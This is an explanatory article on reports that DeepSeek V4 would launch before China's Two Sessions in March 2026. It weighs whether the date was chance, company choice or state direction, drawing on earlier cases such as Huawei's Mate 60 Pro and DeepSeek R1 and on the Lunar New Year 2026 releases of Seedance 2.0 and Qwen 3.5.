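# The reported timing of DeepSeek V4 for China's Two Sessions in March 2026

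## DeepSeek, the Two Sessions and what a launch date can signal

DeepSeek V4 is a pair of large language models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are open-weight, so anyone may download the trained parameters and run them. In late February 2026 the Financial Times reported that V4 would come out in the first days of March, just before the Two Sessions, the yearly meetings in Beijing of China's legislature and its main political advisory body. DeepSeek instead released a preview, a public test version, on 24 April and the official V4-Pro on 13 August.

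By then, many outlets had interpreted the March date as a political act, meant to show off Chinese technology during the country's most-watched political week. Whether they were right depends on who chose the date and why, which is harder to establish because the launch never took place.

### The company and the wait for V4

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. According to *Waiting for DeepSeek new model to test China's AI ambitions* (2026), an AFP story in The Standard, the company began in 2023 as a side project of a hedge fund that had a store of powerful Nvidia processors. That fund, High-Flyer, still owned DeepSeek in the spring of 2026. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek and runs it.

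DeepSeek made its name with V3, released in December 2024. The company said it had trained the model on $5.6 million worth of processors, a figure that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called a "joke of a budget" (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025 and set off a sharp fall in US technology shares. Open weights also added much to DeepSeek's reputation. Developers could take the model for free, alter it and run it on their own machines, which won the company support among people with little money for computing, particularly outside the United States and Europe.

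Almost sixteen months separate V3 from V4. The dated release log on DeepSeek's developer site (DeepSeek, 2026) shows only revisions of V3 and R1 for the rest of 2025 after R1's release: a new V3 in March, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 on 1 December. The next entry is the V4 preview, nearly five months later. The run of small updates had let Alibaba and others take some of the demand for cheap open models, according to the Financial Times report as relayed in PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Poised to Unveil Latest AI Model*. In early 2026, DeepSeek therefore needed V4 to show that it was still at the front and that a leading Chinese model could run well on Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend line.

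A state shareholder would have an obvious way to influence a launch, but DeepSeek had none in March 2026. It had taken no outside capital since its founding and was funded from High-Flyer's profits, according to 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地*, an account of the company's first funding round that June. Liang put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised in that round, more than any other investor, as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Most investors had to put their money into partnerships that Liang manages, and got no votes. The exception was a national AI investment fund, which bought a direct stake with voting rights for 1 billion yuan. State-backed institutions also took part in a far larger round in October, described in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Both rounds came after the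 March date, so the state had no shareholder votes to use in February, though a government can also pressure a company in which it holds no shares.

### What happens at the Two Sessions

The larger of the two bodies is the National People's Congress, a legislature of roughly 2,900 delegates. The other is the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body of about 2,170 members, including scholars and entrepreneurs, according to the state newspaper China Daily.

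China's top political advisory body was due to open its 2026 session on 4 March and the legislature a day later, according to Xinhua's *Press center for China's annual 'two sessions' opens* (2026). The advisory body closed on 11 March, according to Xinhua's *China's top political advisory body concludes annual session* (2026), and the legislature on 12 March, according to its *China's national legislature holds closing meeting of annual session* (2026). The Financial Times report appeared on Friday 27 February, so a launch in the following week but before the first opening would have had to fall on Monday 2 or Tuesday 3 March, a narrow window for a large model.

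*National legislature to convene annual session on March 5* (National People's Congress, 2025) made the schedule public in late December, and the meetings usually begin in early March anyway. DeepSeek, like any other company, could therefore have timed a launch for the Two Sessions without contacts in government.

*NPC 2026* (Changhao, 2026) lists the eleven items on the legislature's agenda and gives a timetable for each day. The premier's Government Work Report, which sets the year's targets, came first. Delegates also considered the budgets, three laws and the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's development plan for 2026 to 2030. They voted on everything on the last afternoon.

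Little of this was still undecided by March. Thomas and Tsering describe how a five-year plan is made in a guide for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. The Communist Party leadership drafts proposals, and a plenum of its Central Committee approves them, in this case in October 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, then turns the proposals into a detailed draft before the legislature sees it. The Government Work Report likewise puts into practice the priorities of a Party economic conference held each December. Delegates discuss the drafts for days but seldom change them substantially.

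A model released on 2 or 3 March would therefore have come too late to shape the plan, but it could have gained attention. More than 3,000 journalists had registered, over 1,000 of them from Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and abroad. Ministers take questions in short sessions after each plenary meeting, and the 2026 timetable also had press conferences on the economy, living standards and foreign affairs. A minister who wants to show that Chinese technology is advancing can cite a new model. A company has reason to want that mention, because ministries and provinces spend the following months turning the plan into sector plans and task lists, and Thomas and Tsering expected next-generation AI to be among the plan's subjects. But official news fills the Chinese press during the meetings, so a company that mainly wants customers might do better in a quieter week.

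### When a date is a signal

A signal here means an act that someone chooses partly to tell an audience something. DeepSeek was going to release V4 at some point anyway, so only its choice of week could have carried a message. The test is whether DeepSeek would have chosen a different date if nobody had been watching that week.

Writers on technology often use "signal" more loosely. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told AFP that the choice of chips for V4 was "a signal of China's AI self-sufficiency trajectory". That choice is better called evidence, because an observer could learn something about Chinese hardware from it even if DeepSeek had picked the chips purely on price and would have preferred to keep quiet about them. A launch date can also be evidence, for instance of how far the engineers had got, even if nobody chose it to send a message.

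PYMNTS, summarizing the Financial Times report, describes the launch as "timed ahead of" the Two Sessions, while Digital Watch describes it as "expected ahead of" them in *DeepSeek V4 tests China’s AI ambitions against US rivals*. Only the first wording implies that somebody chose the date with the meetings in mind.

A launch date is good evidence of a deliberate choice if the company gave something up to meet it, either by holding back a finished model while rivals sold theirs or by rushing out a model with known faults. A company gives up nothing by launching on a convenient date if its model happens to be ready that week. In March, nobody outside DeepSeek could look for signs of a delay or a rushed release because there was no model to examine.

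### Three explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation for the reported date is that DeepSeek meant to release V4 when it was ready, and its best estimate happened to fall near the meetings. DeepSeek's managers could also have picked the week to gain publicity, investors or goodwill in Beijing. Or officials may have asked for the date, in which case any message would have been the government's, sent through DeepSeek.

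| | Chance overlap | Company choice | State direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the date | DeepSeek staff, and the chip and cloud firms preparing for the launch | The same people, plus anyone DeepSeek briefs for publicity | Officials as well, and probably state media |
| Whether it slips | Easily, since the meetings mean nothing to the schedule | If the model is not ready; once the week has gone, so has the hurry | Seldom, and DeepSeek has reason to show at least a preview |
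| What officials say | Nothing beforehand, perhaps praise later | Praise if the launch goes well, without preparation | Prepared mentions in speeches or press conferences |
| Whether other firms move | No bunching around the meetings | Rivals want the same week, each for itself | Several firms launch together, or all leave the week clear for one |

Some of these predictions are much more useful than others. Praise from officials is nearly useless as evidence, because politicians praise successful companies in all three cases. AFP's *China's DeepSeek says releases long-awaited new AI model* quotes Premier Li Qiang telling the March meeting that Chinese models had "spearheaded" the open-source AI ecosystem, but he was talking about Chinese models in general and could have said this without a launch. A mention of V4 by name, written before its release, would have been more useful evidence.

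If several rivals also released models around the Two Sessions, coincidence would be a less likely explanation, but the clustering would not show whether the companies or the state chose the timing. Competition was enough to produce a similar cluster a few weeks earlier, when Chinese developers rushed out models before the Lunar New Year on 17 February in the hope of "stealing the spotlight" from DeepSeek, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* (2026).

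The delay is the most informative row in the table, and it suggests that the state did not direct the launch. If officials had wanted something to show in the first week of March, DeepSeek could most naturally have released a preview, but it did not release one for another seven weeks. However, officials may have made a request that DeepSeek could not meet because the model was unfinished, in which case there would also have been no release that week.

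Two cases don't fit neatly into either column. In the first, a company picks a date because it guesses that officials would like it, though nobody has asked. That belongs under company choice, but outsiders would need testimony or documents to distinguish it from a quiet request. In the second, the state applies pressure on something other than the date. USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, refers to pressure from China's leaders to use domestic hardware and to reported trouble at DeepSeek with Huawei's chips and software. If that trouble delayed V4, government policy affected the launch date without any official choosing it. That would differ from state direction of the date, and it would have made a launch in time for the meetings less likely.

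### Why a missed date does not prove a report false

When a newspaper cites unnamed people on a coming launch, those people are describing the company's plan. The report is accurate if the company had that plan when they spoke, even if the plan later changes because a test fails or a chip partner's software is late.

A few months later, DeepSeek missed a release date that it had announced itself. On 29 June it said that the official V4 would arrive in mid-July, along with a change in its prices, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). It had also emailed the date to developers who pay to use its models, according to *AI丨DeepSeek V4「滿血版」將發布*, an item in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. The official V4-Pro came out on 13 August, about four weeks late. The June announcement was real even though the date slipped, so DeepSeek could also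 have missed an earlier date that it had never confirmed.

The earlier reports about V4 fit the same pattern. In January, The Information reported a target around the Lunar New Year but said the timing was not final, a caveat Lyall repeats in *DeepSeek readies V4 model as Chinese AI challenger targets coding supremacy*. The South China Morning Post later reported that the next flagship needed more time in training, according to Newsquawk's *DeepSeek is expected to only release a minor upgrade to V3*. In April, CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026) carried a report of a target late that month, and that target proved right.

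A missed date is some evidence against the report, because an invented date would also pass without a launch. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 such reports describe real plans, half of which slip, and the other 20 are false and never come true. Sixty of the 100 dates would pass without a launch, and 40 of those 60 reports would have described a real plan. A reader who was 80 per cent confident in the report should therefore drop to about 67 per cent, which is still too high to dismiss the story.

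DeepSeek and the chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026). When it released the April preview, DeepSeek asked readers to rely only on its official accounts, but did not say which of the earlier stories had been wrong.

A launch date is easier to source than the reason for it. By April, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands of new chips, partly to offer V4 through their cloud services. People placing orders that large need to know roughly when a model is coming, but not why its developer chose that week.

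## Earlier launches read as political, 2023 to 2025

By February 2026, journalists and analysts had spent more than two years looking for political meaning in the timing of Chinese technology launches. The habit largely began with a Huawei phone that went on sale while an American cabinet member was visiting China.

### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and Gina Raimondo's visit

On 29 August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro on its website with no advance publicity, and the first batch sold out within an hour. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, was in China from 27 to 30 August. Her department runs the export controls that were supposed to keep advanced chips away from Huawei, and the phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor made in China.

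Chinese social media users immediately linked the launch to Raimondo's visit. *Netizens excited over Huawei's latest Mate60 series* (2023), in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted some who called the phone the "best souvenir" for her. Others recalled the J-20 fighter's first test flight in 2011, during a visit by US defense secretary Robert Gates. TechCentral reported that many people in China thought Huawei had picked the date deliberately. Asia Business Daily's *China's Huawei 'Surprise Launch' Smartphone* gave Korean readers the same interpretation, but it drew on Global Times and so adds little independent evidence.

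In Washington, the accusation was aimed at the Chinese government. At a House hearing in September, the Republican congressman Darrell Issa told Raimondo that she had been "bushwhacked" and that the timing "wasn't an accident", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *‘You Were Bushwhacked’*. Raimondo said that the announcement had upset her and that the US had no evidence Huawei could make such phones "at scale". Toh's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones* also reported the lack of evidence. When an interviewer suggested in April 2024 that the launch had been "kind of in your face", Raimondo replied that she clearly had their attention and that the chip was years behind American ones (CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production*). She did not accuse anyone in either exchange of choosing the date because of her.

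Huawei gave a different reason for the timing, telling users in a letter that the day marked the shipment of its 100 millionth Mate phone. On 20 September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the launch had been an attempt to embarrass Raimondo. The spokesperson Mao Ning answered, "It's the company's own decision as to when to launch a new cellphone" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 20, 2023*, 2023). Her answer doesn't show whether officials were involved, because a ministry would say this either way.

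Huawei's decision to sell the phone early is better evidence. Sales began about two weeks before the launch event, which Huawei had never done with a yearly flagship, according to TechNode's *Huawei springs surprise with early sales of Mate 60 Pro* (2023). Huawei evidently moved the date, which makes pure coincidence harder to believe. But it also had commercial reasons to go early. TechNode mentions leaks about the phone, and industry observers told Global Times that Huawei may have wanted a head start on Apple, whose new iPhone was expected on 12 September. Either reason would explain an early sale, but not why it began on 29 August rather than a week later. The shipment milestone does explain the day, though a company has some freedom in choosing when to celebrate a milestone.

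Washington had announced Raimondo's trip on 22 August, and a week was long enough to bring forward an online sale of phones already in a warehouse. Huawei's managers could therefore have used the visit without any help from officials. The best of the three explanations is that the company chose the date itself, with the visit perhaps one motive among several. State direction remains possible, but little evidence supports it. A day after the launch, Global Times was still relying on speculation and an anonymous enthusiast for its account of the chip. If officials had planned the sale to demonstrate Chinese chipmaking, they would probably have given a state newspaper firmer information, unless they also wanted to keep the chip secret.

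Huawei's autumn launch event then fell on 25 September, which Pan pointed out in *Tech war* was the second anniversary of Meng Wanzhou's return to China. Meng, a senior Huawei executive and the founder's daughter, had spent nearly three years under house arrest in Canada. Huawei thus had two important dates in a month that each coincided with something political. Perhaps Huawei likes symbolic dates, but anyone looking for a meaningful event near a launch will usually find one.

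### DeepSeek R1 and the crowded week of 20 January 2025

This problem is worst for R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. At least five events in the surrounding days could make that date seem significant.

| Event | Date in 2025 | What R1's date could then mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules | 13 January | A reply to American controls | A week is enough to schedule a release, but not to build a model |
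| Donald Trump's second inauguration | 20 January | An attempt to shake American confidence | The release drew little general attention that day |
| Premier Li Qiang's symposium, which Liang attended | 20 January | An achievement for Liang to bring to the premier | The official account of the symposium does not mention R1 |
| Stargate, a $500 billion US data-center project | 21 January | A counter to the American announcement | R1 was already out |
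| Lunar New Year | 29 January | Staff finishing work before the holiday | It explains the period, but not the day |

The most direct accusation concerned the inauguration. *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, said R1's timing "appears to be a calculated move" to rattle confidence in American AI leadership. In *Silent Saboteurs*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) noted that R1 came out the week after the export rules. They called the sequence ironic, which does not imply that anyone planned it.

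Other analysts saw the Chinese releases as a response to Stargate. Lim (2025), in the Fortune article *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model*, reported the view that a flurry of them amounted to "coordinated psyops" against the previous week's American announcements. According to Time, Trump presented Stargate on his first full day back in office. That was the day after R1's release, so Stargate could have prompted R1 only if DeepSeek had advance word of the project. The startup MiniMax had also released its MiniMax-01 models about a week before Stargate. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL did come afterwards, on 27 January.

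Lim also gave a simpler explanation, that the companies were releasing their best work before a holiday of at least a week. This accounts for the whole cluster, including the models that preceded Stargate, without requiring the companies to have coordinated. Deepika Giri of the research firm IDC told Lim that it was hard to say whether the companies had timed their models for the holiday, but thought that China needed to reinforce its position in global technology. China may well have needed to, but that doesn't explain the timing, because the need would have been the same in February.

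People also used "psyop" to accuse DeepSeek of fabricating its results. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls this "simply false" and notes that researchers at US universities had reproduced some of the results. The work was therefore real, but DeepSeek could still have chosen the release date for effect.

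The trade press covered R1 during inauguration week, but people took a few days to grasp its significance, as Verdict described. Markets reacted a week after the release, on Monday 27 January, when the Nasdaq fell 3 per cent and Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. If DeepSeek had wanted to disrupt the inauguration, it would presumably have sought more attention on the day.

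The accusations came later still, in Lim's article on 28 January and the FDD brief on 30 January, when the damage R1 had done to American share prices was already well known. People easily assume that such a large effect was intended. If investors had ignored R1, few people would have asked why DeepSeek released it on a Monday in January.

R1's release date fits three motives equally well. DeepSeek may have timed the release to the inauguration in Washington, Liang may have wanted something to show the premier at the symposium, or the staff may simply have wanted to finish before the holiday. These motives would have led to different release dates only if one of the events had moved, and none did. Chance overlap, made more likely by the holiday, requires the fewest assumptions, and nothing DeepSeek has made public suggests a political motive.

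### Liang's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

Liang attended the premier's symposium on the day R1 was released. CGTN's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) dates the meeting to 20 January. A readout from the state broadcaster CCTV, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest*, lists Liang among nine speakers. He looked conspicuously young beside grey-haired academics and officials in CCTV's pictures, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile.

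The order of events that day is less certain. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says Liang ordered the release around noon and then left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, but it gives no source. This sequence is possible because the symposium took place in the afternoon.

The meeting was directly connected to the Two Sessions because it was part of revising the 2025 Government Work Report, as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* explained. Liang was the only speaker from a company that builds large language models. The others included two bankers, two robotics experts and a champion gymnast. The invitation gave Liang a reason to want a new model out by the time he spoke.

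Officials made no visible use of R1's release. CCTV's readout of the symposium covers fiscal policy, innovation and living standards but doesn't mention R1. If the state had directed the release, a prepared mention would be expected, and the symposium would have been an easy place for it. The organizers must also have chosen their guests before they could see how the world received R1. DeepSeek's V3, released in December, would have been reason enough to invite Liang. His presence therefore strongly suggests that Beijing was already interested in DeepSeek, but does little to show that it chose R1's release date.

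Four weeks later, on 17 February, Liang was among the technology executives who met Xi Jinping. By then R1 had been world news for three weeks. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi at the meeting that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about China's lack of advanced chipmaking. Ren also said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

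A politically chosen launch date is more plausible for V4 than for R1. When DeepSeek released R1, few people outside the field knew the company, and it could not count on the leadership to notice a launch, as it could after the February 2025 meeting. But the leadership was also paying attention to other AI companies. In January 2026, MiniMax's chief executive became only the second guest from an AI company, after Liang, to speak at the premier's symposium, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

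### QwQ-32B, Manus and the Two Sessions of 2025

The closest precedents for a V4 launch around the Two Sessions got the least political attention. In 2025 the advisory body met from 4 to 10 March and the legislature from 5 to 11 March, according to *2025 年全国两会专题学习材料* (2025), study material that Beijing Institute of Technology issued to its Party branches. Two well-known AI releases fell on 6 March, the legislature's second day. Alibaba published QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model that it said could match R1 at a small fraction of its size. The startup Butterfly Effect opened an invitation-only test of Manus, an agent meant to do tasks such as research or screening job applicants with little supervision.

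Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose by about 8 per cent that day, partly because of the new model, but the Hong Kong market as a whole also rose strongly. Li Qiang had delivered the Government Work Report the day before, with a renewed commitment to the AI+ initiative, a program for spreading AI through the economy. Investors buying Chinese technology shares on 6 March could react to both the model and the report, and the share price does not show how much each contributed. A listed company also has an ordinary commercial reason to launch during the meetings, because investors are already thinking about its industry.

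Neither company tied its announcement to the Two Sessions, and the releases didn't set off arguments about timing like those over the Mate 60 Pro and R1. People mostly compared the two products with DeepSeek. Competition is enough to explain both dates, because every Chinese developer had been under pressure to compete with R1 since January.

Such an overlap would also happen quite often by chance. If Chinese companies made, say, 100 notable AI releases a year, at random times through the year, the chance of at least two falling in the eight days from 4 to 11 March would be about two in three. For one company's yearly flagship and one four-day visit, as with Huawei and Raimondo, the chance is about one in ninety. That figure makes the Huawei case look more remarkable than it was, because observers would have been just as struck by a launch during a summit or a round of sanctions. Still, it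 is a reason to take the Huawei coincidence more seriously than the one in March 2025.

DeepSeek released no model during those meetings, but officials still talked about the company because of the model it had released six weeks earlier. Lou Qinjian, the legislature's spokesman, praised DeepSeek at the press conference before the session opened. China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* describes DeepSeek's worldwide recognition and the dancing robots at that year's Spring Festival gala as background to Chen Changsheng's explanation of the Government Work Report's plans for AI. Chen was a deputy head of the group that drafted the report.

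## Lunar New Year 2026: V4 expected, Seedance 2.0 and Qwen 3.5 released

The industry expected V4 around the Lunar New Year on 17 February 2026, before anyone linked it to the Two Sessions. DeepSeek did not release V4 then, but rivals released at least ten products from 10 to 16 February.

### The forecast of 9 January

The expectation came from one report by The Information, an American technology news site, which wrote on 9 January that DeepSeek would launch V4 "in the coming weeks". It cited two people with direct knowledge of the plan, who said the model had beaten existing Claude and GPT models at coding when DeepSeek employees tested it on the company's own benchmarks. DigitalToday, a Korean technology site, relayed The Information's target date, around the Lunar New Year in mid-February, and its warning that the schedule could change.

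Other outlets, including Reuters, dropped the warning. Reuters' *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February* gave mid-February for the launch, and a summary above the story described V4 as "set to launch" then. But Reuters added that it could not immediately verify the report and that DeepSeek had not responded to its request for comment.

Five weeks later the press was still relying on the same two people. A Reuters round-up of holiday launches in Gulf Times cited The Information for V4, and so did The Express Tribune's *Chinese AI rivals intensify competition as DeepSeek prepares new model launch*. A reader in February could have found dozens of articles about V4's expected release and mistaken them for independent confirmations. Outsiders had better evidence about Alibaba's next model, Qwen 3.5. According to The Express Tribune, Alibaba's developers had submitted code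 supporting the "upcoming Qwen 3.5 series models" to Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models, which usually means a release is close.

### DeepSeek's longer context window

On 11 February, in the forecast week, DeepSeek released an update to some users of its app. It raised the chatbot's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1 million. A user could then paste in a whole book and ask a question about it. The update also extended the chatbot's knowledge from July 2024 to May 2025, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Expands Context Tenfold as Zhipu Rolls Out New Model* (2026).

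Some people took this for V4, or for the last trial before it. The timing matched the forecast, and The Information had reported that V4 was good at handling very long coding prompts, which need a large context window. Longport's *Is the new model from DeepSeek here?* suggested that it might be the final "gray" test, a trial on a limited group of users. The article's writer asked the chatbot, which answered that it was probably the last version of the V3 series, not V4. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot has no reliable information about its own version unless its developers supply it.

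DeepSeek announced no new model and added nothing to its release log, which is better evidence against the V4 theory. The February version also still could not interpret images.

The V4 that DeepSeek released on 24 April had a context window of 1 million tokens, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek may therefore have used the app in February to try out techniques meant for V4, or it may have extended the old model separately. Either way, DeepSeek was testing long-context features on the public at about the time the two sources had given, which makes a February target somewhat more believable but doesn't show that V4 was finished.

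### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had the most talked-about launch of the holiday with Seedance 2.0, a model that generates short videos with sound. According to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), a user can combine written instructions with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, and get up to 15 seconds of video with several shots and stereo sound. For example, a user could supply a storyboard and pictures of a character and a room, and get a video of the character acting out the storyboard in that room. The model can also edit or extend an existing clip. ByteDance acknowledged flaws, including occasional distorted audio and difficulty keeping several characters consistent.

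Sources disagree about the launch date because ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in stages. Asia Society's *China 5*, a weekly briefing, gives 7 February. On 9 February, ChatAI's *ByteDance Introduces Seedance 2.0 With Longer, Multi-Shot AI Video Generation* (2026) described the model as open to a limited group of users in China through two ByteDance apps, Jimeng and Jianying. ByteDance officially announced the model on 12 February, but the announcement begins "We recently launched", which places the launch earlier. A date between 7 and 11 February, such as the 10th, therefore refers to the limited test, and 12 February refers to the official announcement. V4 also has two launch dates, one for its preview and one for its official release, so it has two chances of coinciding with a political event.

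Clips spread well before the unveiling. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reproduces a post of 11 February in which Ruairi Robinson shared a video made from a two-line prompt. Elon Musk praised the model on X. Chinese AI shares rose by as much as 20 per cent on the release, according to Asia Society, and one user made a two-minute science-fiction film for about $45. Fortune's *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates* (2026) reported that Rhett Reese, who wrote the *Deadpool* films, responded on X that "It's likely over for us". Many people compared the reception with DeepSeek's a year earlier, although the industry had expected V4 to cause the sensation.

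The film industry objected. On the day of the official launch, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, called on ByteDance to stop. Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter a day later, accusing ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of its characters, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures followed. On 20 February the MPA sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, demanding that ByteDance list its countermeasures in writing within a week (Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026)). Japan's government also opened an inquiry. ByteDance temporarily stopped the model from generating realistic faces and protected characters on 15 February, according to a timeline in Caixin's *ByteDance Halts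 Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026).

These complaints delayed the release abroad. ByteDance had planned to launch Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March, as an app and as a service for businesses, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*. The Information reported on 14 March that the company had paused the launch, and people close to ByteDance confirmed this to Caixin two days later.

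The pause was short, and by late March ByteDance was adding the model to its video editor CapCut country by country, starting with Indonesia, Brazil and five others. It reached Europe on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April, according to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026). CapCut initially blocked videos made from pictures of real faces and put an invisible watermark in everything the model produced. The dispute with the studios lasted until 17 August, when ByteDance and the MPA signed an agreement on copyright safeguards, as Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reported. By then ByteDance had replaced the model with Seedance 2.5.

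ByteDance had planned to start selling Seedance worldwide within days of the Two Sessions' closing on 12 March. It set that date before it knew how the studios would react, then changed it because of their reaction. Had it kept the date, someone would probably have called the launch a show of confidence by Beijing. ByteDance's cloud unit published its Chinese prices for Seedance on 4 March, the day the advisory body's session opened, but nothing suggests that this was more than a coincidence.

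### Qwen 3.5 and three billion yuan of free orders

Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 on Monday 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve. The open-weight version, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them, about 4 per cent, to generate each token. Its mixture-of-experts design divides much of the network into many small parts, and a routing component selects a few of them for each token. Running the model still requires storing all of it, an 807-gigabyte download according to Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, but takes only as much computation as a much smaller model. Alibaba (2026) put the model on a par with its older Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters.

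Qwen 3.5 accepts text, images and up to two hours of video, and answers in text. It covers 201 languages and dialects, up from 119 in the previous series. Qwen3.5-Plus, the version Alibaba hosts for paying customers, has a default context window of 1 million tokens, the same size as DeepSeek's new one. On its page *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks the hosted version 13th of 158 models at the time of its release. That is a good result for a model with low running costs, though it is some way behind the top models.

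Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 on New Year's Eve, an odd day to publish a model for software developers, since the public holiday had begun the day before and many of them would have gone home. Alibaba may have only just finished the work. It may also have wanted to release Qwen 3.5 before V4 so that reviewers wouldn't compare the two from the first day.

On 2 February, Alibaba announced that it would spend 3 billion yuan, about $431 million, to attract consumers to its Qwen app over the holiday. That was three times what Tencent had promised for its Yuanbao chatbot and six times Baidu's budget, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). The offer began on 6 February with vouchers for milk tea, which people ordered by asking the chatbot. Alibaba wanted them to get used to buying things through an AI model.

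Users placed 10 million orders in nine hours, and the demand crashed the app (Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026)). Wu Jia, who runs Alibaba's consumer business, later said that the company had forecast 1 million orders for the first day and received 15 million, according to Deep News' *Qianwen President Wu Jia*. By 11 February the total had passed 120 million. Nearly half came from rural areas and county towns, and about 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase, according to Alibaba's own account (Wang, in *Qwen App's CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders*). The Information reported that each voucher was worth 25 yuan. If every order had used one, 120 million orders would have cost the full 3 billion yuan Alibaba had set aside, six days before the New Year. Wu said that spending had gone over the plan.

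Alibaba's return on this spending is less clear. The research firm QuestMobile counted more than 73.5 million people using Qwen on 7 February, close to the number for ByteDance's Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China. Doubao then ran promotions with state television's New Year gala and passed 144 million daily users. Use of the apps fell after the holiday, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), an NPR story. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, told NPR that he ordered his free milk tea through Qwen, then went back to Doubao and never used Qwen again.

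### Why so many companies launched before the holiday

The list below comes mostly from the round-up in Gulf Times.

| Date in February 2026 | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tencent | HY-1.8B-2Bit, a compressed model for phones |
| 10 | Dexmal | DM0, a model for robots |
| 11 | Zhipu | GLM-5, an open-weight model for coding and long tasks |
| 11 | MiniMax | M2.5, an open-weight model |
| 11 | iFlytek | Spark X2, trained entirely on Chinese chips |
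| 11 | NetEase Youdao | LobsterAI, a desktop assistant |
| 11 | DeepSeek | Longer context window in its chatbot |
| 12 | ByteDance | Seedance 2.0, official launch |
| 13 | ByteDance | Seedream 5.0 Lite, an image generator |
| 14 | ByteDance | Doubao 2.0 |
| 16 | Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 |

During the Lunar New Year holiday, hundreds of millions of people travel home and spend hours on their phones, talking to relatives, sending money and shopping. Asia Society calls it the most valuable time of year for a technology company to make its app the one people open by default. Families give each other red envelopes of cash at the New Year, and technology companies have long handed out digital ones. Morgan Stanley estimated that the leading AI apps spent more than $1.1 billion on holiday promotions in 2026. George Chen, an analyst at the Asia Group, told NPR that a similar battle between Alibaba and Tencent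 over payment apps about ten years earlier had helped Chinese e-commerce grow.

Doubao 2.0 fits this explanation well. ByteDance released it, along with the Seed 2.0 models that power it, two days before the New Year's Eve gala, which would expose Doubao to the largest television audience of the year.

GLM-5 and the open-weight version of Qwen 3.5 are mainly for developers, so consumers' free time doesn't explain their timing. The memory of R1 in January 2025 matters more, since it drew so much attention over the previous holiday that little was left for anyone else. According to the Gulf Times round-up, DeepSeek's rivals wanted at least to avoid another surprise. A developer that launched before V4 would face comparison only with DeepSeek's older models and wouldn't risk having to explain why anyone should use its model instead of V4.

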